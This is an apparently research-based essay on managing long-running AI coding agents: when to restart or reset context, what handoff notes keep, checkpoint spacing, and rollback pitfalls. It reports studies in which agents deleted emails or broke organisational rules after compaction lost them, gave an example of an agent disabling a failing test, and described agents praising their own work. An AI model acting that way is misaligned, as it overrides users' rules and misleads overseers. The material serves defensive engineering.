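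Jain and Vedam's experiments used 194 runs on 19 issues in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics. The issues come from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real software problems and hidden tests check the result. In the first set of runs, two models each attempted seven issues five times, with up to 30 model calls per attempt. From the recorded attempts, they calculated what would have happened if an operator had restarted every unfinished attempt after 16 calls. GPT-5.6 Luna's success rate would have risen from 82.86% to 85.14%. DeepSeek V4 Flash's would have fallen from 68.57% to 26.29%, because many of its successful attempts needed more than 16 calls.

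Luna's gain came from one failed attempt. On one of the seven issues, four of the five attempts succeeded early, and the fifth was still unfinished after 16 calls and later failed. Replacing that attempt with a fresh one that has a 4/5 chance of success adds 1/7 × 1/5 × 4/5, or 2.29 percentage points. The gain did not reappear in 60 new runs on 12 other issues. On seven of these issues, every attempt succeeded within 15 calls, so the cutoff had no effect. On the five harder ones, only one of the 25 attempts succeeded, at call 23, and a restart after 16 calls would have prevented that success.

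Jain and Vedam then asked whether there was enough data to choose between continuing and restarting for any particular issue. They compared the two at six points in the run, using statistical intervals strict enough to give a 95% chance that all their conclusions were right. None of the 103 comparisons in which at least one attempt was still running gave a clear answer, which isn't surprising with five attempts per issue. Under the same strict method, an operator would need 90 attempts without a success to conclude that the success rate is below 10%, or 42 if making only a single decision.

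They also tested a context reset triggered by a warning sign. When an agent working on one of four hard issues produced three malformed tool calls in a row, they cleared the conversation and started a new context with the original issue and a short summary of the changed files, leaving the files themselves as they were. The reset was triggered in 18 of 20 runs. None of the 20 solved its issue, compared with one of 20 runs without resets, and the average cost rose by 57%. Repeated malformed calls had ended 90% of the runs without resets and ended none of the runs with them, but the agents then kept working until they reached the limit. A monitoring dashboard would have shown an improvement even though the agents solved no more issues. With so few successes in either group, the experiment can't exclude a modest benefit on other tasks.

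### Finding the right moment to restart

A restart at the right moment could still be valuable, and *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* measured how valuable. Its *prefix value* is the probability that an agent succeeds if it continues from a given step within its remaining steps. To estimate this, the experimenters took 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified, reconstructed the exact state of each run at many steps, and let the agent continue from each step several times, for an average of 331 continuations per run. A run's *restart point* is the first step at which a fresh attempt with the remaining budget would be at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than continuing.

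On the affected tasks, restarting at this point raised expected success from 0.44 to 0.57. Simpler rules lowered it:

| When the agent restarts | Change in expected success |
|---|---|
| At the measured restart point | +0.13 |
| Always at step 10 | −0.07 |
| Always at step 30 | −0.17 |
| At the first mistake according to GPT-6.1 Sol | −0.04 |
| At the first mistake according to GPT-6 Astra | −0.07 |
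| At the first mistake according to GPT-5.5 | −0.08 |
| At the first mistake according to OpenAI o3 | −0.03 |

The four judges were language models that read the whole transcript and marked the first mistake. Restarting at the marked step produced a net loss for all four, although o3 showed a gain of 0.01 when the analysis left out runs that had reached the step limit. GPT-5.5 and o3 often marked a mistake so late that a fresh attempt had too few steps left. The two GPT-6 models marked earlier steps, but they also marked a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs, where a restart would throw away a success.

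The gain of 0.13 depends on the optimistic assumption that the policy would never restart a run that was going to succeed. The experimenters assumed this because they had measured prefix values only for failed runs. On those runs alone, always restarting at step 10 gives an expected success of 0.37, against 0.29 for the measured restart point. Always restarting at step 10 does worse overall because it also restarts the successful runs. Much of the measured restart point's advantage therefore comes from leaving successful runs alone, but an operator watching a live run doesn't yet know whether it will succeed.

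To check the calculation, the experimenters ran 240 real restarts, eight for each of the 30 failed runs that had a restart point. The restarts succeeded 39% of the time, compared with a predicted 45% and an estimated 26% for continuing. In 13 of the 30 runs, the restart point was step 0, where restarting is the same as continuing and any predicted gain is noise. Restarts of these runs succeeded 26% of the time, about the same as the 27% estimated for continuing. The gain came from the other 17 runs, where restarts succeeded 49% of the time, compared with an estimated 25% for continuing. That gap is probably somewhat too wide, because the selection favoured steps at which continuing happened to score badly, but it is still large enough to suggest that some runs reach a point where a fresh start is better.

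Recognising that point from the transcript is much harder. The largest drop in prefix value typically came 28% of the way through a run, and in 81% of these decisive steps the agent only read something, for example by running a search that led it to the wrong part of the code. In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for early warning signs in 147,002 coding-agent runs. They gave several kinds of monitor the first part of a run, usually 20,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). The monitors ranked a successful attempt above a failed attempt at the same task about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. They did somewhat better when comparing attempts at different tasks, because some tasks are harder than others.

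Restarts chosen by a monitor could beat random ones by up to 2 points because the monitor directed more of its restarts to hard tasks, where there were fewer successes to lose. They could still be a bad idea because the monitor couldn't tell which attempt at a task was going badly. With a total budget of 75,000 tokens, restarting the half of the runs with the lowest scores reduced the share of tasks solved by about 5 to 8 points compared with letting every run continue. Continuing solved more tasks at a lower average cost in 216 of the 224 combinations of model, budget and threshold that Srinivasan and colleagues tested.

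Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, had more success with a small monitor that reads the recent steps throughout the run. On Qwen3.6-27B, the monitor caught 30.5% of failing runs when allowed to stop about 5% of successful ones, and 68.3% when allowed to stop about 25%. At the looser setting, restarting from scratch raised the share of solved tasks only from 66.6% to 66.8%, because many of the interrupted runs would have succeeded. Restarts that made the old attempt's code changes available to the new one raised it to 71.8% but used 44% more tokens. These restarts also received a fresh budget, while those of Srinivasan and colleagues had to finish within the remaining budget.

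### From failed tasks to broken rules

All these restart studies measure whether the agent completed its task, so their results apply only partly to rule violations. Their monitors had to predict a failure that would become certain only at the end of the run. A violation detector looks for something that has already happened, and a program can often find it in the log, for example by checking whether an approval came before a deletion. The poor forecasts in *Continue or Restart?* therefore don't imply that violations are hard to detect.

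A false alarm also does less harm if it triggers a context reset than if it restarts the agent from nothing. A full restart can discard a coding agent's successful work, which is why the fixed restart at step 10 did so badly. A context reset keeps the files, so after a mistaken one the agent mainly loses the time it needs to find its place again. The losses from fixed restarts are therefore weak evidence against scheduled resets. The trial on the four hard SymPy issues is a closer comparison because it kept the files, and its extra cost brought no benefit.

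Jain and Vedam show that restarts are favoured when an agent becomes less likely to finish the longer it works, whereas resets help against violations when violations become more likely over time. The 16-call cutoff was harmless for Luna but disastrous for DeepSeek, which suggests that an interval chosen for one model may not suit another. The same may be true of intervals chosen to limit violations, because q₀ and q₁ probably differ between models too.

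The confusion between hard tasks and bad runs applies most directly to resets. A monitor trained on logs from many tasks could learn to recognise the tasks that provoke violations, and it would then raise many correct alarms in cases where a reset gains nothing. An operator can check for this by comparing the monitor's scores for clean and violating runs of the same task, as Srinivasan and colleagues did. Passing this test shows only that the monitor can recognise a bad run, and a randomised comparison is still needed to find out whether a reset helps that run.

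## What must a reset remove, and what must it keep?

Even a well-timed reset fails if the text that raised the hazard remains in the model's context. The number of violations a reset prevents falls linearly as the carry-over (ρ) rises. With 50 steps left in the running example, a reset prevents 7.5 violations at ρ = 0, 3.75 at ρ = 0.5 and none at ρ = 1.

These figures assume that each reset either works completely or fails. A reset that always halves the hazard prevents about 1.0 violations, as many as a perfect reset prevents on a task where even a fresh agent faces a 10% hazard. Removing the cause in half of the cases therefore prevents more violations than weakening it in all of them.

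A reset can also remove too much. If it erases the agent's instructions along with the record of the violation, the new agent may be more dangerous than the one it replaced.

### What text survives each method

Full clearing removes the old agent's actions and its reasons for them, unless the handoff note repeats them. The escalated state can still survive in the note, which may contain an excuse such as "approvals are not working, so publish directly", or in the files, which may contain a script that skips the approval step. Reading that script could affect the new agent much as the old context did. Full clearing should produce the least carry-over, provided the note is clean.

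A sliding window keeps the most recent part of the history. In the version that *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) describes, the software always keeps the general instructions and the initial task, and removes the oldest messages until the rest fits. This is the wrong order for clearing a violation, which is the newest item in the context when it happens and so leaves last. Suppose the agent stays escalated as long as any violation is in its window. A window of *W* steps is then clean only after *W* clean steps in a row. If each step is clean with probability *c*, the average wait is

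(1 − cᵂ) / ((1 − c)cᵂ)

At the escalated hazard of 20%, *c* is 0.8, and the wait is about 10 steps for a 5-step window, 42 for a 10-step window and more than 400 for a 20-step window. Only a very short window clears the state within the running example. Short windows helped in the bookkeeping test by Sinha and colleagues, but that task needed almost none of its history.

On other tasks, a short window makes the agent forget what it has found. *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?* (2026) compared two ways of shrinking the context to a fifth of its size. When the software replaced old turns with a summary of observed facts, the agent completed 83% of its tasks, compared with 80% with the full context, and made about as many tool calls. When the software dropped the old turns, the agent completed fewer tasks and looked things up three times as often. The summary left out the agent's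 earlier reasoning, apparently without harm. That is encouraging for resets, because any excuse for a violation is most likely to be in that reasoning.

Deleting old tool results removes the bulkiest text but little of the record of what the agent did. *Context engineering* (He, 2026), an Anthropic guide, explains that this method replaces old results with short placeholders but keeps the user's messages, the agent's reasoning and the record of each call. If an agent has deleted a protected file, the command and the reasoning before it stay in the context, and only the computer's reply is removed. Carry-over should therefore be close to 1 if the agent's own behaviour raised the hazard. It could be lower if the cause was in a tool result, such as a web page with misleading instructions. The method is still an inexpensive way to save space. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM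 Agents* (2026), an earlier study on SWE-bench Verified found that agents with placeholders solved as many issues as agents with model-written summaries, at lower cost.

According to He, a compaction summary draws on user messages, reasoning, tool calls, results and earlier summaries. The summary might leave out a violation, list it as finished work, or turn it into a plan to continue in the same way, so carry-over could be anywhere between 0 and 1. The software starts compaction when the context reaches a set length, by default 150,000 tokens in Anthropic's service, whether or not a violation has occurred.

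None of these studies measured ρ for rule violations. The best available evidence concerns other unwanted behaviour and failed tasks.

### Why Anthropic used resets and then dropped them

Anthropic built a harness for coding projects that last many hours. In the first version, one agent divided a specification into a list of tasks. A coding agent then built one feature at a time and left structured notes for the next session, which started with an empty context.

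Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to wrap up its work early when it seemed to be nearing its context limit, a habit Anthropic calls "context anxiety". Compaction was not enough to stop this, so Anthropic reset the context completely, although this made the harness more complicated, slower and more expensive to run.

According to the same post, Claude Opus 4.5 largely lost the habit. Anthropic then dropped the resets and ran each project as one continuous session with automatic compaction. After the release of Opus 4.6, it also stopped dividing the work into short sprints. The post warns that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model can't do, and these assumptions go out of date as models improve.

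In Sonnet 4.5, then, one kind of behaviour substantially persisted after compaction. The post gives no rates, and the length of the context, rather than an earlier mistake, seems to have caused the behaviour. The post is therefore better evidence that the right method depends on the model than that compaction preserves an escalated state.

### Do failed attempts spoil later ones?

*Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) makes a formal case for clearing the context between attempts. An attempt consists of *T* tool calls, all of which must succeed. In a clean context, each call fails with probability ε₀, so the attempt succeeds with probability p₀ = (1 − ε₀)ᵀ. If a failed attempt is still in the context, each call fails with a higher probability ε₁, so the next attempt succeeds with a lower probability p₁ = (1 − ε₁)ᵀ. This model is much like the escalating-hazard model, with failed attempts in place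 of violations.

If old attempts stay in the context, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

With a clean context each time, it is

1 − (1 − p₀)ᴷ

Yang's theorem states that clean retries do better whenever *K* is at least 2. The difference between the two chances is

(1 − p₀) × [(1 − p₁)^(K−1) − (1 − p₀)^(K−1)]

Since p₁ is below p₀, the first term in the brackets is larger and the difference is positive. The printed proof mistakenly has p₁ above p₀, which contradicts the model's assumption and makes the difference negative, yet its conclusion is still that clean retries are better. The theorem is correct once the sign is fixed, but it follows almost directly from the assumption that a contaminated attempt is worse than a clean one. Whether that assumption holds for real agents is an empirical question.

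Yang's evidence comes from Verdent, a coding system that solved 76.1% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified at the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts with a 76.1% chance each would have solved 98.6%. Solving the formula for p₁ gives 0.113, so the chance of success per attempt appears to fall from 76.1% to 11.3% after a failure. Yang reports a fitting error below 0.001, but this is little evidence for the formula, because one free parameter fitted to one number will match it.

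Harder leftover tasks explain the lower success rate on later attempts equally well. Suppose Verdent always solves 69.3% of the issues, never solves 17.1%, and has a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining 13.6% on every attempt, whatever is in its context. It would then solve 76.1% at the first attempt and 81.2% within three, as observed. Later attempts would succeed less often only because Verdent could never solve most of the issues left over. Yang calculates that clean contexts would let Verdent solve 21% more issues with the same number of attempts, but if the issues were divided this way, clean contexts would add none.

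Yang's other data make this alternative more plausible. USEagent, another coding system, started every attempt afresh, so no failed attempt could contaminate the next. It solved 33.2% of its tasks at the first attempt and 49.5% within five, well below the 86.7% expected if attempts were independent. Yang's formula would show an apparent drop in the success rate per attempt from 0.332 to 0.068, even though no old context could have caused it. Yang attributes USEagent's shortfall to differences in task difficulty, which the model does not include. Such differences could also explain much or all of Verdent's shortfall. Separating the effect of old context from that of task difficulty would require retrying the same failed issues with and without the old attempt in the context.

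The restart experiments by Wang, Lyu and colleagues suggest that a failed attempt can leave something useful, which is a reason to doubt Yang's further recommendation to clear the context before every retry. Access to the old code changes made restarts more successful. At the looser alarm setting on Qwen3.6-27B, restarting from nothing lost 27.5% of the interrupted runs that would have succeeded, compared with 8.8% when the changes were available. It also rescued fewer of the runs that would have failed, 20.2% compared with 28.9%.

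The new agent in these experiments received no text from the old attempt's history. The software replayed the old commands, saved the resulting code changes, and offered them as an optional layer, initially switched off. A note warned the agent that the changes might be correct, incomplete or wrong, and told it to reproduce the reported bug before applying them. Wang, Lyu and colleagues chose this design because they had noticed that long text summaries anchored the new attempt to the old one's faulty reasoning. They report no measured comparison with such summaries, so their results show that passing on code changes is better than passing on nothing, but not whether it is better than passing on a good text summary.

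Their method also delays stopping the agent, which matters more after a violation. The old agent continued past the alarm until it had gone five steps without an edit, so that the software didn't save a half-finished change. Stopping at once raised the share of would-be successes that were lost from 8.8% to 18.8%. But an agent in the escalated state would commit one more violation on average during five such steps.

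### How a reset can lose the rules

A rule the user gives in conversation often exists only in the context. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* notes that an agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading its files, but a rule missing from the summary is lost. The agent may still complete its task as well as before, so the loss may not show in its success rate.

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent that reviewed an inbox and suggested emails to delete. The user had told it not to act until instructed. It deleted nothing before compaction in any of 100 sessions. After compaction, the user asked it to continue but did not authorise any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 of the sessions. This happened in 2 of the 25 sessions where the compaction summary had kept the user's rule (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where the summary had dropped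 it (37%).

In a larger test with 750 cases for most methods, summaries and other forms of compaction kept an average of only 17% of such rules. Keeping only the five most recent turns preserved almost none. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* suggests that rules disappear because the context is rewritten, not because it is shortened. The result for recent turns counts against this, because that method drops older turns without rewriting anything. A rule is safe only if the method keeps the message that contains it.

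In one scenario, summaries kept about 90% of the rules when the history was 10,000 tokens long, and a smaller share as it grew to 100,000. This is a reason to reset earlier, while the history is still short.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether losing the rule causes the violations. Seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing people outside the company, and later a request that would break it. They never broke the rule with the full history in context, but did so in 30% of cases after compaction. The violation rate was 38% when the summary omitted the rule and 0% when it kept it. Chen then edited summaries for one model, GLM-5.1. It broke the rule in 60% of cases when the summary lacked it, and in none when the rule was added back to the same summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) similarly found violations in 87% of cases when a compacted context omitted the limits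 on the agent's authority, and in none when it included them. In these tests, compaction therefore seems harmless as long as it preserves the rules.

The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that reads it. In Chen's tests, GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of cases with its own summaries and in 53% with summaries by DeepSeek's model. Compaction did not weaken rules in the system message, which the software leaves unchanged, but violations rose by 50 percentage points when the same rules were in a user's message and by 33 points when they were in a tool result. Most of the harm involved rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit. Even without a rule, models usually refused actions such as disclosing a customer's social security number.

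Each of Chen's episodes ended with a request to do something forbidden, so these rates are much higher than an ordinary hazard per step. They still show how a reset could do more harm than good. Suppose an agent without the rule violates it at 40% of steps. Over the 50 remaining steps, it would commit 20 violations, compared with 10 if the operator leaves the escalated agent alone and 2.5 after a perfect reset. A reset that otherwise works would cause net harm if it loses the rule more than 43% of the time.

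Repeated resets increase the risk of losing a rule. A reset every 10 steps in a 100-step run requires nine handoffs. If each note is based on the one before and has a 90% chance of keeping a given rule, the rule survives all nine handoffs 39% of the time. The operator can avoid this by copying the rules from the original instructions at every reset.

A rule can also lose influence while it is still in the context. In the GHOST study, Shen and colleagues did not compact or reset the context. With a short history, GPT-5.5's rate of unsafe completions was 1.0% whether or not the user restated the rule. After about 6,000 tokens of unrelated conversation, the rate rose to 12.4% when the user didn't restate it. A reset that shortens the history and keeps the rule might therefore make violations less likely even if none has occurred yet, although Shen and colleagues did not test this.

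A reminder has to state the rule itself. In the same study, Qwen3.5-4B completed 31.1% of the tasks unsafely when the rule was far back in the history. A general reminder, which left the model to find the rule, reduced this only to 28.0%. Automatically restating the relevant rule reduced it to 4.3%.

### The cost of adding text

Even if restating a rule helps, repeating all the instructions at every step could make an agent less reliable. Serval (2026) found in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* that inserted text can disrupt a task the model otherwise does perfectly. Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, processed a ledger of 400 records. For each one, it increased a counter by one, copied a code, added two numbers and reported whether the code had appeared before.

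Without any inserted text, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. With a block of irrelevant text before each record, it lost count in all 20 runs, although its copying and adding errors did not clearly increase. Relevant text also made it lose count. A list of the codes seen so far helped the model recognise duplicates, but it still lost count in every run. When Serval repeated the rules before each record, the model made a mistake with duplicates within 25 records in all eight runs on the main test machine, and lost count in six. Serval treats this last result as an observation because there were so few runs.

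A short, exact statement of the current count worked much better. In a 200-record test with the irrelevant block, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs. It lost count in no runs when the correct count preceded each record, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length was used instead. The experimental software had the correct count, and a real system would need an equally reliable source.

Correcting an error without removing it was less dependable. When Serval altered one of the model's past answers so that the count was 10 too high, the model carried the error forward in all 20 runs. In another test, Serval reminded the model of the correct count once, after its first mistake. The count then stayed correct for at least five records in 8 of 15 runs, but the model later made another error in 4 of those 8. This suggests that removing a false statement from the context is safer than leaving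 it and adding a correction, at least for a simple counter and a non-thinking model.

Shen and colleagues restated a rule once, when a task resumed, whereas Serval repeated all the rules before every record. A handoff note is closer to the first approach because it can restate the rules at each reset without adding text to every step.

### What to put in a handoff note

The rules should come first, in their original words. Software should copy them from the instructions so that they don't depend on a model's summary. Chen's version added about 47 tokens after each compaction and reduced violations from 30% to zero in the main experiment. Wang, Zhang and colleagues preserved more than 90% of the user's rules by using a separate program to collect them and append them to the summary. Asking the summarising model to pay attention to rules preserved less than 40% of them in long chats.

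The note also needs the task as the user originally described it. In one inbox session, the user asked only for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. Restating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13 out of 100. A misleading description of the task may account for some of the remaining 13.

A reset must keep the exact scope of each approval, because permission to publish one update can easily become permission to publish any update. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), which studies unsupported rules in agents' own handoff summaries, includes a prompt for listing each approval requested and the exact answer, or "none". *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a related problem in systems that condense an agent's memory. In 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model,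 a claim was kept but its source's limits on its use were lost. Storing a label for the source's authority with each memory eliminated the resulting unauthorised actions.

The note should then list what is finished, what remains and when to stop. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) found that compaction can make agents less sure of all three. Compaction also weakened the effect of recent events that should have changed the agent's next action, so the note should put any correction from the user on its own line. Where possible, the operator should take counts and file states directly from the tools, since Serval's model relied on a wrong number in its history every time.

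The note should record findings as observed facts, without the reasoning that led to them. Fact-only summaries preserved task performance in *What Does Context Compression Cost an Agent?*, and leaving out the reasoning may avoid the anchoring that Wang, Lyu and colleagues noticed. The note should also warn that unfinished work is unchecked and include a way to test it, as in their restarts.

The hardest decision is how much to tell the new agent about the violation. It may need to know that a file is missing or that an update went out without approval, but a full account could bring back the influence that the reset was meant to remove. A reasonable compromise is a note that states the present condition and the rule that applies, such as "Version 2.1 is live without approval; publish nothing further until the release manager replies", and leaves out how the old agent justified its action.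 No study cited here has tested this wording against a full account or against saying nothing. The old agent is a poor choice to write the note, because Anthropic found that agents tend to praise their own work and that a separate evaluator is easier to make sceptical.

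## Where should checkpoints go, and what can a rollback not undo?

The next agent can learn from a handoff note that an update went out without approval, but neither the note nor the reset repairs the damage. To restore damaged files, the operator needs a checkpoint saved before the damage occurred.

Checkpoints also protect work against crashes. If the machine fails after three hours, the agent can continue from its last save instead of starting again. The main question for crashes is how often to save, but for deviations it matters more how long the operator keeps each save and whether that save is clean.

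### How often to save

Suppose a save takes *C* minutes and crashes come *M* minutes apart on average. If the agent saves after every *T* minutes of work, saving takes up about C/T of the time. On average, a crash comes halfway through an interval and destroys T/2 minutes of work, which costs another T/(2M). The total loss is

C/T + T/(2M)

and it is lowest where the two terms are equal:

T = √(2CM)

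If each save takes 1 minute and crashes come 200 minutes apart on average, the best interval between saves is 20 minutes. Saves and lost work then each take up 5% of the time. An interval of 10 or 40 minutes raises the total loss only from 10% to 12.5%, so the exact choice isn't critical.

This formula comes from Young's *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval* (1974). Young averaged the time lost to saves and repeated work over random failure times, then simplified the result by assuming that a save is short compared with the time between failures. For an IBM mainframe with 15-second saves and a failure about every 14.7 hours, this gave an interval of 21 minutes. He also assumed that someone notices each failure at once. He acknowledged that real failures tend to cluster, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't.

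Daly (2006), in *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps*, allowed for failures during restarts and for several failures in one interval. His formula, for *C* below 2*M*, is

T = √(2CM) × (1 + ⅓√(C/(2M)) + C/(18M)) − C

In the same example, Daly's formula gives 19.3 minutes instead of 20. The correction matters more when failures are frequent. With a 5-minute save and a failure every 15 minutes, Young's formula gives 12.2 minutes and Daly's gives 9.1. The time needed to restart after a failure doesn't affect the best interval, although it did in Daly's simpler first model.

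Some errors show up only when a program checks the work at the end of an interval. The agent then has to redo the whole interval, rather than half of it on average. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) explains that this removes the factor of 2 from Young's formula. If checking and saving together take 1 minute and errors come 200 minutes apart, the best interval is √200, or about 14 minutes.

### When to space saves unevenly

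Under constant hazard, saves should be equally spaced. If the mean time to failure is *M* minutes, a segment of *w* minutes fails with a probability of about *w*/*M* and loses *w*/2 minutes on average when it fails, so its expected loss is *w*²/(2*M*). With *M* = 200, two 20-minute segments have a combined expected loss of 2 minutes, while a 10-minute and a 30-minute segment have a combined expected loss of 2.5 minutes. Lengthening one segment adds more expected loss than shortening the other removes, and because the hazard is constant, no part of the run is safer than another to justify a longer segment.

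Saves should get closer together if the hazard rises during the run, and further apart if it falls. We can apply Young's formula to each part of the run, using the hazard at that point in place of 1/*M*. With 1-minute saves, the interval is 40 minutes while the hazard is 1 in 800 per minute, 20 minutes at 1 in 200 and 10 minutes at 1 in 50. This approximation works as long as the hazard changes little within one interval.

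The cause of the rising hazard also matters after a rollback. If a growing context makes crashes more likely, restoring an early checkpoint shortens the context and lowers the hazard, so checkpoints should be further apart again. If the later parts of the task are more dangerous, the spacing should depend on the agent's progress. Both schedules minimise lost time, whereas the interval for context resets balances resets against violations.

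### Saves that contain the deviation

Young's formula assumes that the last save is good. If nobody notices a deviation, however, later saves preserve it.

Suppose an agent saves every 20 minutes, and a deviation can go unnoticed for up to 50 minutes. At minute 71, the agent edits a configuration file so that a failing test no longer runs. A reviewer notices at minute 121. The saves from minutes 80, 100 and 120 all contain the edit, and the last clean save is from minute 60. An operator who keeps only the latest three saves has to restart the task.

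If the longest detection delay is *D* and the interval between saves is *T*, the operator must keep *D*/*T* saves, rounded up, plus one, which makes four in this example. Each save must stay available for the detection delay plus one interval, or 70 minutes. When the delay is no longer than the interval, two saves are enough, as *Recomputation Enabled Efficient Checkpointing* (2017) notes for hardware errors.

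Real delays vary, and planning for the average leaves too few saves. Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2013), in *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing*, calculated the risk that a system has no clean save left. If delays follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, the probability that the latest *k* saves all contain a given error is at most

e^(−(k−1)T/μ)

With a mean delay of 50 minutes and saves every 20 minutes, the limit is 30% for four saves. Getting it below 1% takes 13 saves.

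Aupy and colleagues also prove that, if errors and detection delays are exponentially distributed and the operator can keep every save, the delay doesn't change the best interval between saves. A late discovery adds the same amount of time however often the agent saves. If storage is limited, wider spacing lets the same number of saves cover a longer period. By the formula above, four saves would have to be about 77 minutes apart to keep the risk below 1%. In *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function*, Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues (2024) likewise find that when the detection delay is very long, the interval should be at least as long as the delay.

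An operator who has kept enough saves still has to find a clean one. Aupy and colleagues suggest checking the state just before saving it. This works if the check detects every error, but an agent's software tests could all pass after the agent has renamed someone's account. Once a deviation is discovered, the operator knows what to look for and should check each older save for it before restoring one. *Soft Errors Detection and Automatic Recovery based on Replication* (2020) describes a system that keeps a chain of saves because recovery may take several attempts. If the deviation leaves a lasting trace, the operator can start in the middle of the chain and halve the range with each check. Finding the last clean save among 50 then takes about six checks.

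### Would restoring the agent have been enough?

Wang and colleagues' study of 95 failed runs suggests that faults can remain in a run for a long time. In the 88 runs from its main dataset, the fault usually entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median delay before the symptom appeared was 67% of the run's length. In a 100-step run with a save every 10 steps, an operator would need to keep eight saves to cover a 67-step delay, and might as well keep every save.

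Detection need not take as long as the gap between fault and symptom, because Wang and colleagues defined the symptom as the wrong final output or the end of the run. In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the error before that point, and in 32 of those the evidence was there when the fault entered. Agents acted on it in only seven runs. A separate checker that read the same evidence might have caught many faults much earlier.

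According to the study, returning the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. Another 56 runs had a faulty plan, brief or stop rule, which the restored agent would have followed again. In the other four, the fault had spread to shared state that a local restore doesn't reach.

The agents' own attempts to recover never fully removed an error. They responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but only four of these responses removed even part of the deviated state. Typically, the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the loop, so the loop returned in another form.

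These findings are judgements that a language model, Claude, made from logs of the runs, and Wang and colleagues had no human annotations of the same kind to check them against. They did have human labels for the decisive mistake in 88 runs, and Claude placed the fault within one step of it in 59% of them. Nobody reran the agents from restored states, so the figures of 35 and 56 are untested. The second may be too high, because a restored agent could choose a different plan by chance. A faulty task brief, however, would remain after a restore.

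### Rewinding files and context together

Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested real rollbacks in *AgentRewind*. Their software saves the agent's context and working folder at every model decision, so the spacing of saves hardly matters. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it chooses an earlier save and writes a memo of what it has learned, such as which ideas were wrong. The software then restores the files and context together and adds the memo.

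On 82 engineering tasks with 5 to 12 requirements each, GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% by continuing and 87.8% with rewinding. Zhuang and colleagues also copied 50 runs that had already failed. Continuing rescued 8% of them, and rewinding rescued 30%. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, where rewinding raised success from 78.7% to 83.1%.

They also removed parts of the system one at a time:

| What the agent gets after a failure | Tasks completed |
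|---|---|
| No rollback | 62.2% |
| Restored files and context, with the memo | 87.8% |
| Restored context and the memo, but not the files | 43.9% |
| Restored files and the memo, but not the context | 65.9% |
| Restored files and context, but no memo | 51.2% |

Rewinding without the memo did worse than continuing. This result supports the view that a restored agent often repeats its mistake. The earlier advice to leave reasoning out of a handoff note also needs an exception, because a list of failed approaches seems to help an agent finish its task.

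Keeping the old context lowered performance by 22 points. Past errors may have caused some of that drop, but the old context also describes edits that the rollback has removed. An agent that relies on those descriptions will make mistakes even if its earlier errors don't otherwise affect it.

In one task, the agent had to preserve six deliberately broken image files, but a wrong setting made its tool overwrite them. When the agent continued without restarting or rewinding, it couldn't recreate the originals exactly. Restarting brought them back but discarded its earlier repairs to the software. Rewinding to just before the tool ran restored the images and kept the repairs.

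The agents in these tests received unusually clear warnings, because a program reported the first unmet requirement after each submission. AgentRewind restores only the working folder, so it can't undo network requests or changes to outside services.

### Actions that an agent may repeat

A rollback can also erase the agent's record of what it has done elsewhere. Suppose an agent saves at minute 60, pays an invoice at minute 70, and at minute 121 goes back to the save. The payment stands, but the invoice still looks unpaid in the restored context, so the agent may pay it again. *Safe to Resume?* (2026), which examines 12 checkpointing systems for agents, describes this kind of replay, in which an application resumes from an earlier save and the software can rerun the model and tool calls made after it.

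The operator should store a log of outside actions where a rollback can't change it, and the restored agent should read it before acting. The agent should also save immediately after each outside action, even if Young's formula gives a longer interval. Otherwise, a crash can return it to a state saved before the action.

An agent may repeat an action even without a rollback if it can't tell whether the first attempt worked. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied this with LIMBO, a test environment with six simulated services, including payments, email and social media. Nine models attempted tasks over 25,930 episodes while LIMBO introduced faults.

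When only the confirmation of an action was lost, the six strongest models usually checked whether the action had happened, and they created duplicates in just 0.5% of episodes. When the original request was still in progress, they created duplicates in 56% of episodes, often because they checked too early, found nothing and sent the request again. The rate was 74% when the network delivered a request twice, a failure that showed the agent no error.

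Li proves that checking can't solve the problem of delayed requests unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. A delayed request looks exactly like a failed one until it takes effect, so an agent that always resends failed requests will sometimes resend one that later goes through. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to 2 hours, waiting an hour before checking still led to duplicates in 16% of episodes.

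An *idempotency key* works better. It is a unique label on a request, and the service carries out requests with the same label at most once. When Li made keys available for every action, the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. When agents retried delayed requests with the original key, none of the 432 retries created a duplicate. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key at first or changed it when they retried. The harness should therefore assign the key and store it outside the checkpoint, because a restored agent might invent a new one.

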